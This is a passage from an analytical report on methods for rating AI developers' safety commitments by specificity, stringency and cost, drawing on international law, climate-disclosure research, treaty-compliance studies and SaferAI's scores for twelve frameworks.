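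Other parts of the analysis are weaker. Coggins and colleagues also argue that the framework can't demand anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is true of every published framework, so by this argument none could earn the top rating, and the scale would stop distinguishing careful from careless drafting. They also conclude that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" dangerous capabilities, because it dropped that level from the framework. OpenAI said the level had played no operational part in its work, so dropping it seems closer to allowing such releases than to encouraging them.

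Exceptions can be specific too. The same framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system, but only if OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival, among other conditions. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards without publicly acknowledging it, anyone who found out could show a breach. The CEO's power to reject safeguards has no such conditions.

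### Borrowing a method from international law

Scholars of international law have long compared promises that are hard to enforce. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) rates agreements on three properties. Obligation is how far the parties are legally bound. Precision is how unambiguously the rules define the conduct they require. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given others, such as a court, to interpret and apply the rules.

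An agreement can rate high on one property and low on another. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise, but its signatories expressly made it non-binding.

Abbott and colleagues also distinguish all three properties from how strict a rule is. If drivers normally drive at 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 40, that vague instruction will slow them down more than a precise limit of 55.

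A scorer would have to redefine obligation to use this method on AI commitments. Abbott and colleagues' scale runs from unconditional legal duties, through escape clauses and words like "endeavor", down to statements that a text isn't binding. An equivalent scale for developers could go from promises a regulator can enforce to a plain "we will", then "we aim to" and "we may".

A precision scale would need worked examples for each rating. Abbott and colleagues concede that comparing the precision of different wordings is difficult "except in a gross sense", and they note that an earlier researcher used a four-point scale without describing the points. The six elements could supply those descriptions.

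Delegation covers who decides whether the developer has complied, which the six elements leave out. A scorer could record whether that is the CEO, the board, an outside auditor or a court. "Protecting children" would rate low on all three properties, which puts it in the same row of Abbott and colleagues' table as spheres of influence. G42's audit promise would rate higher on precision, and also on delegation because an outsider checks compliance.

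### Borrowing a method from climate reporting

Finance researchers have automated a similar rating for companies' climate promises. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used ClimateBERT, a language model they had trained on about two million paragraphs of climate-related news, research abstracts and company reports. The model found passages in annual reports that contain climate commitments and sorted them into specific and non-specific. Their Cheap Talk Index is the share of commitments that are non-specific. The developer with eight vague promises out of 20 would have an index of 40%.

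Bingler and colleagues applied the index to 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020. Companies with more cheap talk increased their total emissions more from 2017 to 2020, but there was no clear relationship over the whole period. The link in the later years is some evidence that the index measures more than writing style. Companies that publicly supported a set of voluntary climate-reporting recommendations had slightly more cheap talk, while those that an investor coalition had targeted for pressure had less.

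An AI version would need a different definition of "specific". According to *Climate-Eval* (2025), the label covers "detailed performance information, details of actions, or tangible and verifiable targets". A precise account of last year's emissions would therefore count as specific, although it contains no promise that anyone could breach. Researchers would have to label AI commitments from scratch, based on whether outsiders could show a breach. The climate researchers' training set for specificity had 1,000 labelled paragraphs. The twelve safety frameworks that SaferAI studied total only a little over 100 pages, so labelling enough text to train a classifier might already mean rating every commitment by hand.

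The software would also have to read whole documents. The ClimateBERT classifiers work on paragraphs and can't be applied directly to entire reports, according to *Discourse vs emissions* (2025). A paragraph-by-paragraph classifier could rate OpenAI's safeguards as specific without connecting them to the clause that lets the CEO reject them.

General-purpose language models can read a whole framework without special training, but they also need a clear definition of a commitment. In one example from *ESGPT* (2026), GPT-5.1 and three other models found no commitment in a company's description of how it trains, tests and approves staff for safety-sensitive roles. *ESGPT* treats this as a mistake because the procedures show a safety system in operation. But a description of current practice isn't clearly a promise to continue it, so the four models may have been right.

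Companies might also tailor their wording to the rating software. Bingler and colleagues cite research showing that companies adjust the wording of their reports once they expect algorithms to read them. A developer could add dates and numbers to trivial promises and leave the important ones vague, so a person should check the ratings of the most important promises.

### When vagueness is reasonable

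Developers can object that they have to be vague, because nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards will work on future models. A precise promise might commit them to a useless test. SaferAI accepts that flexible wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but says it is more worrying in one that outsiders are supposed to enforce. It also found that developers describe their security measures more precisely than their safeguards against misuse. That fits the objection, since security teams can draw on established cybersecurity protocols.

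Legislators face the same difficulty. American antitrust law forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade" without listing them all, and Abbott and colleagues regard imprecise rules combined with strong delegation as a common and effective response to uncertainty. This approach works because courts decide what the words mean and build up precedents. Where there is no court or similar body, they observe, the people governed by a vague rule usually interpret it themselves. Most AI developers interpret their own frameworks in this way.

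Uncertainty also excuses only some kinds of vagueness. A developer may know too little about its next model to state a threshold for dangerous autonomy, but it knows who works for it and can set itself a deadline. Uncertainty therefore doesn't explain why Google DeepMind stopped naming the councils that review its decisions, or why xAI no longer promises to notify law enforcement immediately.

A developer that can't specify a safeguard can still be specific about how it will choose one. It could promise, for example, "At least 30 days before each release, we will publish our current risk threshold, and a named outside reviewer will report publicly on whether the model is below it." The threshold can change as the science improves, but a missing report would still be a breach.

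A scorer should give a vague commitment a low specificity rating even when the developer had a good reason for the wording. The rating describes whether outsiders could recognise a breach, and the reason for the wording doesn't change that. The scorer can record the reason next to the rating, so that readers can see whether the commitment is vague because of an unsolved technical problem or because the developer left out a deadline.

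## Rating how stringent a commitment is

A stringency rating measures how far a commitment falls short of an outside benchmark, so the result depends heavily on which benchmark the scorer picks.

OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework, for instance, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but doesn't specify what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study done at the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, gave OpenAI 10% for this on a criterion taken from other high-risk industries. No other developer scored higher on that criterion, so OpenAI's definition is far behind other industries but level with the best in AI.

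| Benchmark | What it requires | How OpenAI's definition compares |
|---|---|---|
| Other high-risk industries | A limit on how likely the harm may be, as well as on how bad | Far short, because it gives no probability |
| Best practice among peers | Whatever the most demanding competitor has promised | Level with the best |
| The EU's Code of Practice | A "clear and measurable" threshold for the acceptable level of each risk | Debatable, because it puts numbers on the harm but not on the acceptable risk |

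### Choosing a benchmark

SaferAI bases its standard on aviation, nuclear power and finance, where companies have managed serious risks for decades. Under this standard, a company might accept less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. The standard doesn't change when AI developers weaken their policies. However, some of these industries' practices may not be possible for AI yet, since nobody can reliably estimate how likely a future model is to cause a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a low rating is still informative, because the public faces the same danger whether a developer ignored a known method or had none to use.

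The main advantage of comparing developers with their peers is that it's harder for a developer to dismiss a practice as unrealistic if a competitor has already promised it. The disadvantage is that the standard drops whenever the leading developer weakens its commitments. Peer comparison also can't identify commitments that the whole industry lacks. All twelve developers scored 0% on three of SaferAI's criteria, including a commitment not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

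Common practice is a lower standard than best practice. METR lists nine elements that many safety frameworks share, such as evaluation schedules and plans for updating the policy, but doesn't score how well each developer handles them. A scorer who used this list as a benchmark would mostly learn which developers had omitted an element.

A legal code has more authority than a standard that a non-profit chose. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories must send the AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), they must also explain how they use their risk thresholds to decide which risks to accept.

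Other parts of the code are less definite. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) summarises the code as requiring "appropriate" safety mitigations and "adequate" cybersecurity. A scorer would have to judge adequacy against another benchmark, probably the practice of peers or of other industries. The scorer must also choose the right document to rate. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored the company's older policy because they considered it more comprehensive.

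The most useful approach is to rate each commitment against a fixed standard from other industries and show the best practice among peers beside it. Readers can then see how far a developer falls short of the standard and how much of that gap a competitor has already closed, at least in its written commitments.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues took this approach in their study, which they published in December 2025 and later revised. They scored 12 developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover four dimensions, each of which counts for a quarter of the total:

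- Risk identification covers how a developer finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the developer will accept, and which test results trigger which safeguards.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves, such as protecting model weights and preventing misuse, and checks on whether they still work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the results.

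A framework gets 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention the matter, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Anthropic, for example, got 100% on how often developers test their models because it set intervals in both time and computing power used. Naver, a South Korean company, got 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, and OpenAI got 0%.

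One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 marks. The researchers published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each mark, so readers can see the basis for any mark they disagree with.

| Developer | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
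| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
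| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The developers concentrated on known risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. None scored above 10% on looking for unknown risks, although an early version of OpenAI's framework had promised a dedicated workstream for this. No developer set a measurable target for safeguards, such as stopping 99% of attempts to get dangerous help from a model. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6%.

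Some individual promises were much stronger. Amazon described its security measures in nearly three pages, named specific encryption standards, and scored 74% for protecting its models. xAI listed five concrete steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, and the researchers considered this list the leading practice in the industry.

Every framework is scored on the same 65 criteria, so a developer that made only four promises would score less than 20%, even if all four were flawless and fell under the four criteria with the most weight.

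### The peer ceiling

The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary developer that copied the best promise any real developer had made on each criterion. Stelling and colleagues took the highest mark on each criterion and combined these marks using the usual weights:

peer ceiling = Σ (weight of criterion × highest mark any developer got on it)

Oversight, one part of the governance dimension, has two equally weighted criteria. OpenAI got 90% for having a board committee that oversees risk decisions, but 0% for oversight by a body outside the board. Anthropic got 25% on the committee criterion and 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its board that receives its safety reports. OpenAI averages 45% and Anthropic 50%, but a developer with both OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust would get 82.5%.

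Across all 65 criteria, the ceiling is 54%. The abstract and executive summary of the revised study give 51%, apparently by mistake. They use 28% as the ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation, but that is OpenAI's score in that dimension. The detailed results give a ceiling of 39% there, which brings the average across the four dimensions to 54%.

The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Developers could close much of it by adopting practices such as risk committees and internal audits, which banks and nuclear operators have long used. In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39%, perhaps because the methods needed for a higher score don't exist yet.

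The ceiling probably overstates what a single developer could achieve. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered to be at the frontier. Such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Taking the highest of twelve marks also tends to select marks that were too generous. An average would partly cancel out these errors if the scorers were sometimes too harsh as well.

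### What the scores miss

Stelling and colleagues scored developers on what they wrote, whether or not they did it. xAI got 75% for promising to report its risks publicly, although it had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish test results. For the same reason, a developer with good practices but a short framework scores too low.

The criteria also reward a developer for having a threshold, even if the threshold is too high to prevent much harm. xAI's framework sets its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is at least ten times higher in deaths and a hundred times higher in dollars. The two thresholds don't serve exactly the same purpose, but xAI's is clearly more demanding. Yet both companies got 50% for describing the harm they won't tolerate, and OpenAI scored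 slightly higher on risk tolerance overall. A scorer who uses these scores to rate stringency needs to check separately how high each threshold is.

The weights are also a matter of judgement. Covering the well-known risks makes up 5% of the total, while promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings makes up about 0.2%. Some rankings depend on the weights. If governance counted for 15% instead of 25%, with the difference shared equally among the other dimensions, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic. But Anthropic would stay ahead of Cohere however the dimensions were weighted, because it scored higher in all four.

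SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this, but even scrupulous scorers would tend to favour a framework their own organisation had advised on, because it is likely to match their idea of a good one. G42 got 90% for its risk committee, while no other developer got more than 25% in that category. G42's 24% may therefore be too high, but the other results hardly depend on it. Without G42, the peer ceiling would fall only from 54% to about 52%.

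Developers without a framework don't appear in the results. Stelling and colleagues counted six companies that had promised in Seoul to publish one but had not. Scoring each of them 0% would lower the median from 18% to 13.5%.

A framework can also score low because its purpose differs from the benchmark's. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing only on catastrophes. Cohere came last overall but got the highest mark for prioritising the most severe and likely risks.

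### Why Meta ranks above Google DeepMind

SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the frameworks, whereas other indices also count work such as safety research and model cards. Meta's framework is more explicit than Google DeepMind's about how its models could lead to a catastrophe and about looking for new risks after release, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion.

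SaferAI's earlier ratings support this explanation. The news outlet Semafor reported in July 2025 that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had twice Meta's score in October 2024. The first round counted all the documents that companies had made public, including research papers. SaferAI later counted only frameworks, partly because counting everything could favour large companies that publish more. Meta also published its framework between the two rounds, so its rise reflects both a new document and a new way of scoring.

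But the difference between text and conduct may not be the whole explanation. The Future of Life Institute grades safety frameworks as a separate domain of its index, using SaferAI's indicators and drawing on its evidence. In July 2026, its reviewers still graded Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C-).

SaferAI's one-point gap is also too small to support a strong conclusion. Raising a single mark from 25% to 50% on one of the most heavily weighted criteria would add 1.25 points to a developer's total. Google DeepMind would have the higher score if risk treatment counted for 40% and the other dimensions for 20% each.

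To measure how ambitious a developer's commitments are, scorers should rate the text of those commitments, as SaferAI does. The adherence rate already covers conduct, so a stringency rating that included conduct would count it twice. Someone who wants to know which company is safer needs an index of conduct, and could reasonably prefer Google DeepMind to Meta even if Meta has promised more.

### Letter grades for safety frameworks

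An earlier paper, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), proposed grading frameworks from A (gold standard) to F (substandard) on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them concrete. It did not grade any companies. Stelling and colleagues objected that broad criteria such as robustness don't specify which practices would satisfy them. SaferAI's longer list names specific practices, which makes the scoring easier to check but also makes it easier for a developer to write a framework just to satisfy the list.

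The rubric groups its criteria under effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Alaga and colleagues suggest that a scorer who wants a single number could use:

(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

The weights in this formula don't affect the ranking. Doubling the weight on effectiveness doubles every company's score, so the order stays the same. A scorer who wanted effectiveness to matter more would have to raise it to a power, for example by squaring it.

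For the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, seven experts graded companies using evidence collected up to 3 June. Each expert graded the domains that suited their expertise, giving one grade per domain and deciding how much each indicator should count. The institute also showed them the relevant parts of the EU code and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois, but only as background, so matching them didn't automatically change a company's grade.

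| Developer | SaferAI's score for its framework | Future of Life Institute's grade for its framework | Future of Life Institute's overall score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 |

The two sets of results mostly agree on the order but give very different impressions of the level, because a B- sounds respectable and 34% sounds like a failure. Some of the frameworks changed between the two assessments, but the choice of standard probably accounts for much of the difference. SaferAI's 100% represents the best imaginable version of practices from industries with decades of experience, and the researchers never expected a developer to come close to it.

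The panel's grades also depend on more than what the frameworks contain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- in this domain without publishing a framework, because reviewers gave them some credit for signing safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. That may be reasonable in a general safety index, but it makes the grades less suitable for measuring how much a company has promised.

### Rating newer policies and single commitments

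SaferAI's figures are for 2025 policies. Its 34% for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Version 3.0 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) replaced it on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause unilaterally if safeguards fell short. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does.

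The change shows how little a single promise can affect a broad score. The criterion on pausing makes up 3.25% of SaferAI's total, and Anthropic scored 50% on it. A drop to zero would lower Anthropic's total by only 1.6 points, though that would put OpenAI first if nothing else changed. Someone who considers the pause the most important promise in the policy would therefore do better to look at it separately.

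According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The updated ratings are the right ones for judging a current policy, but the 2025 scores still suit an assessment of what Anthropic did while version 2.2 was in force.

To rate a single commitment, a scorer can write down what the benchmark would require and compare the commitment with it. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised a review by an outside party about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its own steps, not whether those steps had reduced the risk. If the benchmark is an audit that covers both, a medium rating is fair. A promise of such an audit would rate high, and a promise to "consider outside views" would rate low.

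The stringency rating should depend as little as possible on how firmly a commitment is worded. SaferAI gives lower marks for phrases like "may consider", so a scorer who combined SaferAI's marks with a separate specificity rating would penalise the same phrase twice. One solution is to rate stringency as if the developer had written "will". xAI's statement that "we may notify" law enforcement would then get the same stringency rating as a firm promise to do so, and the word "may" would lower only its specificity rating.

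## Estimating what a commitment costs the developer

The cost of a commitment depends on what the developer would have done without it. Nobody can observe that, so a scorer has to estimate it. Researchers who study treaties face the same problem and have argued about it since the 1990s.

### Do countries only sign easy treaties?

Countries seem to keep most of their treaties, even though usually nobody can force them to. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, gave three reasons to expect this. Following an agreed rule saves officials from weighing the pros and cons again each time. Countries don't have to sign treaties that go against their interests. And governments generally feel obliged to obey the law. When a country falls short, Chayes and Chayes think the cause is usually an ambiguous treaty, a lack of money or expertise to carry it out, or the time needed to make the required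 changes, and rarely deliberate cheating.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call this view the managerial school, because its supporters want to manage breaches through negotiation and assistance instead of punishing them. Downs and his co-authors accept that compliance is high, but think this is mainly because most treaties require little. They define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from "what they would have done in its absence".

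They illustrate the problem with a school-board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. A scorer who looks only at adherence rates makes the same error.

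Both sides agree that countries choose treaties that suit them. Chayes and Chayes therefore expect countries to comply, while Downs and colleagues find compliance unimpressive for the same reason.

Several arms and environmental treaties support the second view. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the US and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, close to what both sides had planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. By contrast, arms-control scholars regard the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as the most ambitious arms agreement ever made, and it also had the most compliance problems. The US built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced.

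Downs and colleagues also use a simple model to explain why deep treaties are harder to keep. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. Each gains if both keep the agreement, but gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. If the other country punishes cheating by raising its tariffs again, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment can't deter it on a cut of more than about 37%. Where nobody punishes breaches, the model predicts that countries will either make shallow agreements or break deep ones.

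However, compliance can be high even when a treaty is expensive to keep. Until 1978, oil tankers discharged three to thirty times as much oil into the sea as international rules allowed. A new convention then required them to have separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and left less room for cargo, yet almost every owner complied. Ports could detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. High compliance is a sign of shallow promises mainly where enforcement is weak, as it was for the White House commitments.

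The case against the managerial school has weaknesses. Downs and colleagues picked their examples to challenge a general claim, and they acknowledge that the treaties aren't typical and that their estimates of depth are crude. Chayes and Chayes were also more careful than their critics suggest. They treated high compliance as a useful assumption because they thought nobody could measure it. They asked, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, likewise notes that an overall compliance rate has no obvious denominator.

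Chayes and Chayes also defend loose agreements as a possible first step toward more serious efforts. The same may be true of AI promises, but a scorer should still rate an undemanding promise as undemanding until the developer replaces it with a more demanding one.

### The Kyoto Protocol's perfect score

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, shows that full compliance can be hard to interpret. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen analysed the final emissions data for the treaty's first period, 2008 to 2012, in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (2016). All 36 countries that fully took part complied. Nine of them emitted more than their targets and made up the difference through the treaty's flexibility mechanisms, which let countries buy carbon units from abroad. The treaty allowed this, so the adherence rate is 100%. Counting only domestic emissions would lower the rate to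 75%.

Critics object that much of this success was "hot air". The treaty set most countries' targets relative to their 1990 emissions. The economies of Russia, Ukraine and some of their neighbours shrank after communism collapsed. These countries' emissions fell well below their targets without any climate policy, so the targets had almost no depth.

The usual reply is that the countries would have met their combined target even without the hot air. They beat it by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, and hot air accounted for 2.2 billion of that. Shishlov and colleagues also considered the rules for counting emissions from land use and forests, which lowered the total by 0.4 billion tonnes, and the absence of the US and Canada, whose participation would have reduced the surplus by about 1 billion. Adjusting for any one of these factors alone would still leave the group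 within its target.

In combination, they would have:

| Adjustment | Surplus (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 |
| Remove hot air | 0.2 |
| Remove hot air and the land-use rules | −0.2 |
| Remove hot air, add the US and Canada | −0.8 |

These sums assume that the factors don't overlap. Credits from projects in developing countries could have added another 0.3 billion tonnes a year, enough to cover the shortfall of 0.2 billion but not the one of 0.8 billion. The reply therefore narrowly answers the hot-air objection on its own.

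Meeting the target without hot air also doesn't show that the treaty changed anything, because countries might have emitted the same amount without it. Michael Grubb, a professor of energy and climate policy at University College London, reports that emissions in the EU and Japan were at least 20% lower than the central projections forecasters made after countries adopted the treaty. This evidence is more direct because it compares actual emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the treaty, as the definition of depth requires. But the 2008 financial crisis also reduced emissions, and forecasters in the late 1990s couldn't have foreseen it, so the treaty probably accounts for only part of the gap.

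Complying cost the EU less than 0.1% of its GDP, and Japan even less. Many experts had predicted costs four to ten times as high. A commitment can therefore change behaviour a lot while costing little, so depth and cost are related but not identical. Advance estimates of what an AI promise will cost may also be too high, especially if the figures come from a developer that would rather not make it.

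The 36 countries are a selective group. The treaty set targets for 38, but the US never took part and Canada withdrew. Both would have found their targets hard to meet, yet neither lowers the adherence rate. Counting both as misses would reduce the rate from 100% to 95%, but this would be unfair to the US, which was never bound by its target. Reporting "36 kept, one withdrawn, one never joined" is clearer. These figures also exclude developing countries, which had no targets.

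### A formula for the cost of an AI commitment

A scorer can turn the idea of depth into a rough estimate in dollars:

expected cost = (chance that the commitment binds × cost if it does) − what the developer would have spent anyway

A commitment binds when the developer has to do something to keep it. The cost then includes staff time, computing power and any revenue lost through delay. The last term covers only spending on the same thing, averaged over the same possibilities. The figures in the following table are invented.

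| | Report each model's capabilities | Delay a release until outside testers approve its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it binds in a given year | 100% | 25% |
| Cost if it binds | $600,000 | $320 million |
| Chance × cost | $600,000 | $80 million |
| Would have spent anyway | $550,000 | $30 million |
| Expected cost per year | $50,000 | $50 million |

In the cheap example, the developer publishes two reports a year at $300,000 each. It would have written most of the text for its customers anyway, so the promise adds only $50,000. This low added cost fits the White House results, in which all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities.

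In the costly example, there is a 25% chance that the testers reject the safeguards. If they do, the developer delays the release by three months, loses $300 million in sales and spends $20 million on repairs, which averages out to $80 million a year. Without the promise, it would have made the same repairs but delayed for only one month, losing $100 million in sales, for an average of $30 million a year. The promise therefore costs $50 million a year, a thousand times as much as the one about reports, though each would count as one commitment in an adherence rate. A promise to stop development altogether, such as Anthropic's former pause commitment, could cost far more.

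The chance that the commitment binds is usually the hardest part to estimate. If it were 5% instead of 25%, the second promise would cost $10 million a year, and if it were 50%, $100 million. A scorer can estimate this chance from how often earlier models failed similar tests and how close current models are to the developer's threshold. Escape clauses also reduce the expected cost. If the chief executive could overrule the testers and would do so half the time, it would fall from $50 million to $25 million. *The politics of trade agreement design* (Baccini, Dür and Elsig, 2015) found that deeper trade agreements generally contain more flexibility. If AI policies follow the same pattern, a scorer should read the exceptions most carefully in the promises that look most expensive.

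To estimate what the developer would have spent anyway, Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation when the parties signed or the trend before then. These can give very different answers. Suppose a developer spent $10 million on safety testing two years before its promise, $20 million the year before and $40 million the year after. The promise cost $20 million compared with the year before, but nothing compared with the trend, because spending was already doubling every year.

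Both methods can also miss changes that a developer makes in anticipation of a commitment. Dür, Baccini and Elsig (2014), in *The Design of International Trade Agreements*, found that trade agreements affect trade even before they come into force. A developer that hires a testing team in March and promises in June to test its models will appear to have promised nothing new, even if it hired the team because of the promise. The same may be true of the early cuts under the Montreal Protocol, since companies could anticipate the treaty.

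Another possible comparison is a similar developer that made no promise, though no two developers are exactly alike. Better still, developers could publish the information themselves. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, for example six months after making it, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed what they did.

The scorer can divide a commitment's cost by the developer's annual spending, much as Grubb compares Kyoto's costs with GDP, because $50 million may be trivial for one developer and ruinous for another. The scorer can then use broad bands, such as low for less than 0.01% of spending, medium for 0.01% to 0.1% and high for anything above that. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year, the promise about reports would rate low (0.0005%) and the promise to delay would rate high (0.5%). Neither rating would change if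 the cost estimate were off by a factor of two or three.

The rating should reflect what the developer could have expected when it made the promise. If the outside testers happen to approve every model, the developer never has to delay a release, but it still took on the risk of a delay.

### Inferring difficulty from pass rates

Estimating costs in dollars takes a lot of guesswork. A scorer who has results for many developers can instead look at how many of them did each thing, on the assumption that fewer will do what is harder. The Rasch model, which psychologists and educational researchers use to analyse tests, makes this idea precise. It gives each test-taker a level and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

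chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(level − difficulty))

A test-taker whose level equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if the level is 1 higher than the difficulty and 27% if it is 1 lower. For AI commitments, the test-takers are developers and the questions are the indicators used to score them.

Three of the four indicators for the White House commitment on information sharing illustrate the method. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, seven shared information with other companies, and two shared it with the government. If the average developer's level is set at zero, a first approximation of an indicator's difficulty is the natural logarithm of the ratio of companies that failed it to companies that passed it. For sharing with other companies, this is ln(9/7), or 0.25. For sharing with the government, it is ln(14/2),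 or 1.95.

The formula doesn't work for joining a forum, because nobody failed and the logarithm of zero is undefined. A common correction is to add half a pass and half a failure to every indicator:

| Indicator | Companies that passed | Difficulty | Difficulty with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 | Undefined | −3.50 |
| Share information with other companies | 7 of 16 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
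| Share information with the government | 2 of 16 | 1.95 | 1.76 |

The value of −3.50 means little more than "very easy". Adding a quarter instead of a half would have made it −4.17.

With the uncorrected difficulties, a developer at level 1 would have a 68% chance of sharing information with other companies and a 28% chance of sharing it with the government. These estimates are approximate because they treat all 16 companies as if they were at the same level. A full Rasch analysis estimates the companies' levels and the indicators' difficulties together, which usually spreads the difficulties further apart.

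Sixteen companies are also very few for this method. The 95% interval is about 0.5 to 3.4 for the estimate of 1.95 and about −0.7 to 1.2 for the estimate of 0.25. Sharing with the government is probably harder, but the intervals overlap, so this isn't certain.

### When a low pass rate doesn't mean a high cost

The scorers' rules can determine how difficult an indicator appears. Wang and colleagues gave the point for sharing information with the government only to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the same institute, but the scorers didn't count membership because they found no evidence that companies shared non-public information there. They also excluded government contracts and testimony to Congress. If they had counted consortium membership, every company would have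 passed, and the indicator's difficulty would have dropped from 1.95 to about −3.5 with no change in what the companies did.

The same indicator also depends on an outside body, because a company can't sign an agreement with a government institute unless the institute wants one too. Some of the other 14 companies might have been willing to share information at little cost but never had the opportunity.

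Secrecy can make inexpensive measures look difficult. Only Anthropic got the point for detecting insider threats, but other companies may have programmes they have not disclosed. If so, the pass rate reflects how willing companies are to discuss their security, which may have little to do with what it costs.

A commitment can look easier than it is when it doesn't apply to every company. The 14 full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images suggest a difficulty of −1.95, but many of them went automatically to companies that made no models for generating audio or images. Leaving out those companies would lower the pass rate and raise the estimated difficulty.

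The most serious problem arises with own-promise lists, because developers choose what to promise. Suppose eight of ten developers don't promise independent audits because they find them too difficult or expensive, while the other two promise audits and keep the promise. The pass rate among those that promised is 100%, so audits look easy. If the other eight don't have audits, the pass rate among all ten is 20% and the difficulty is ln(8/2), or 1.39.

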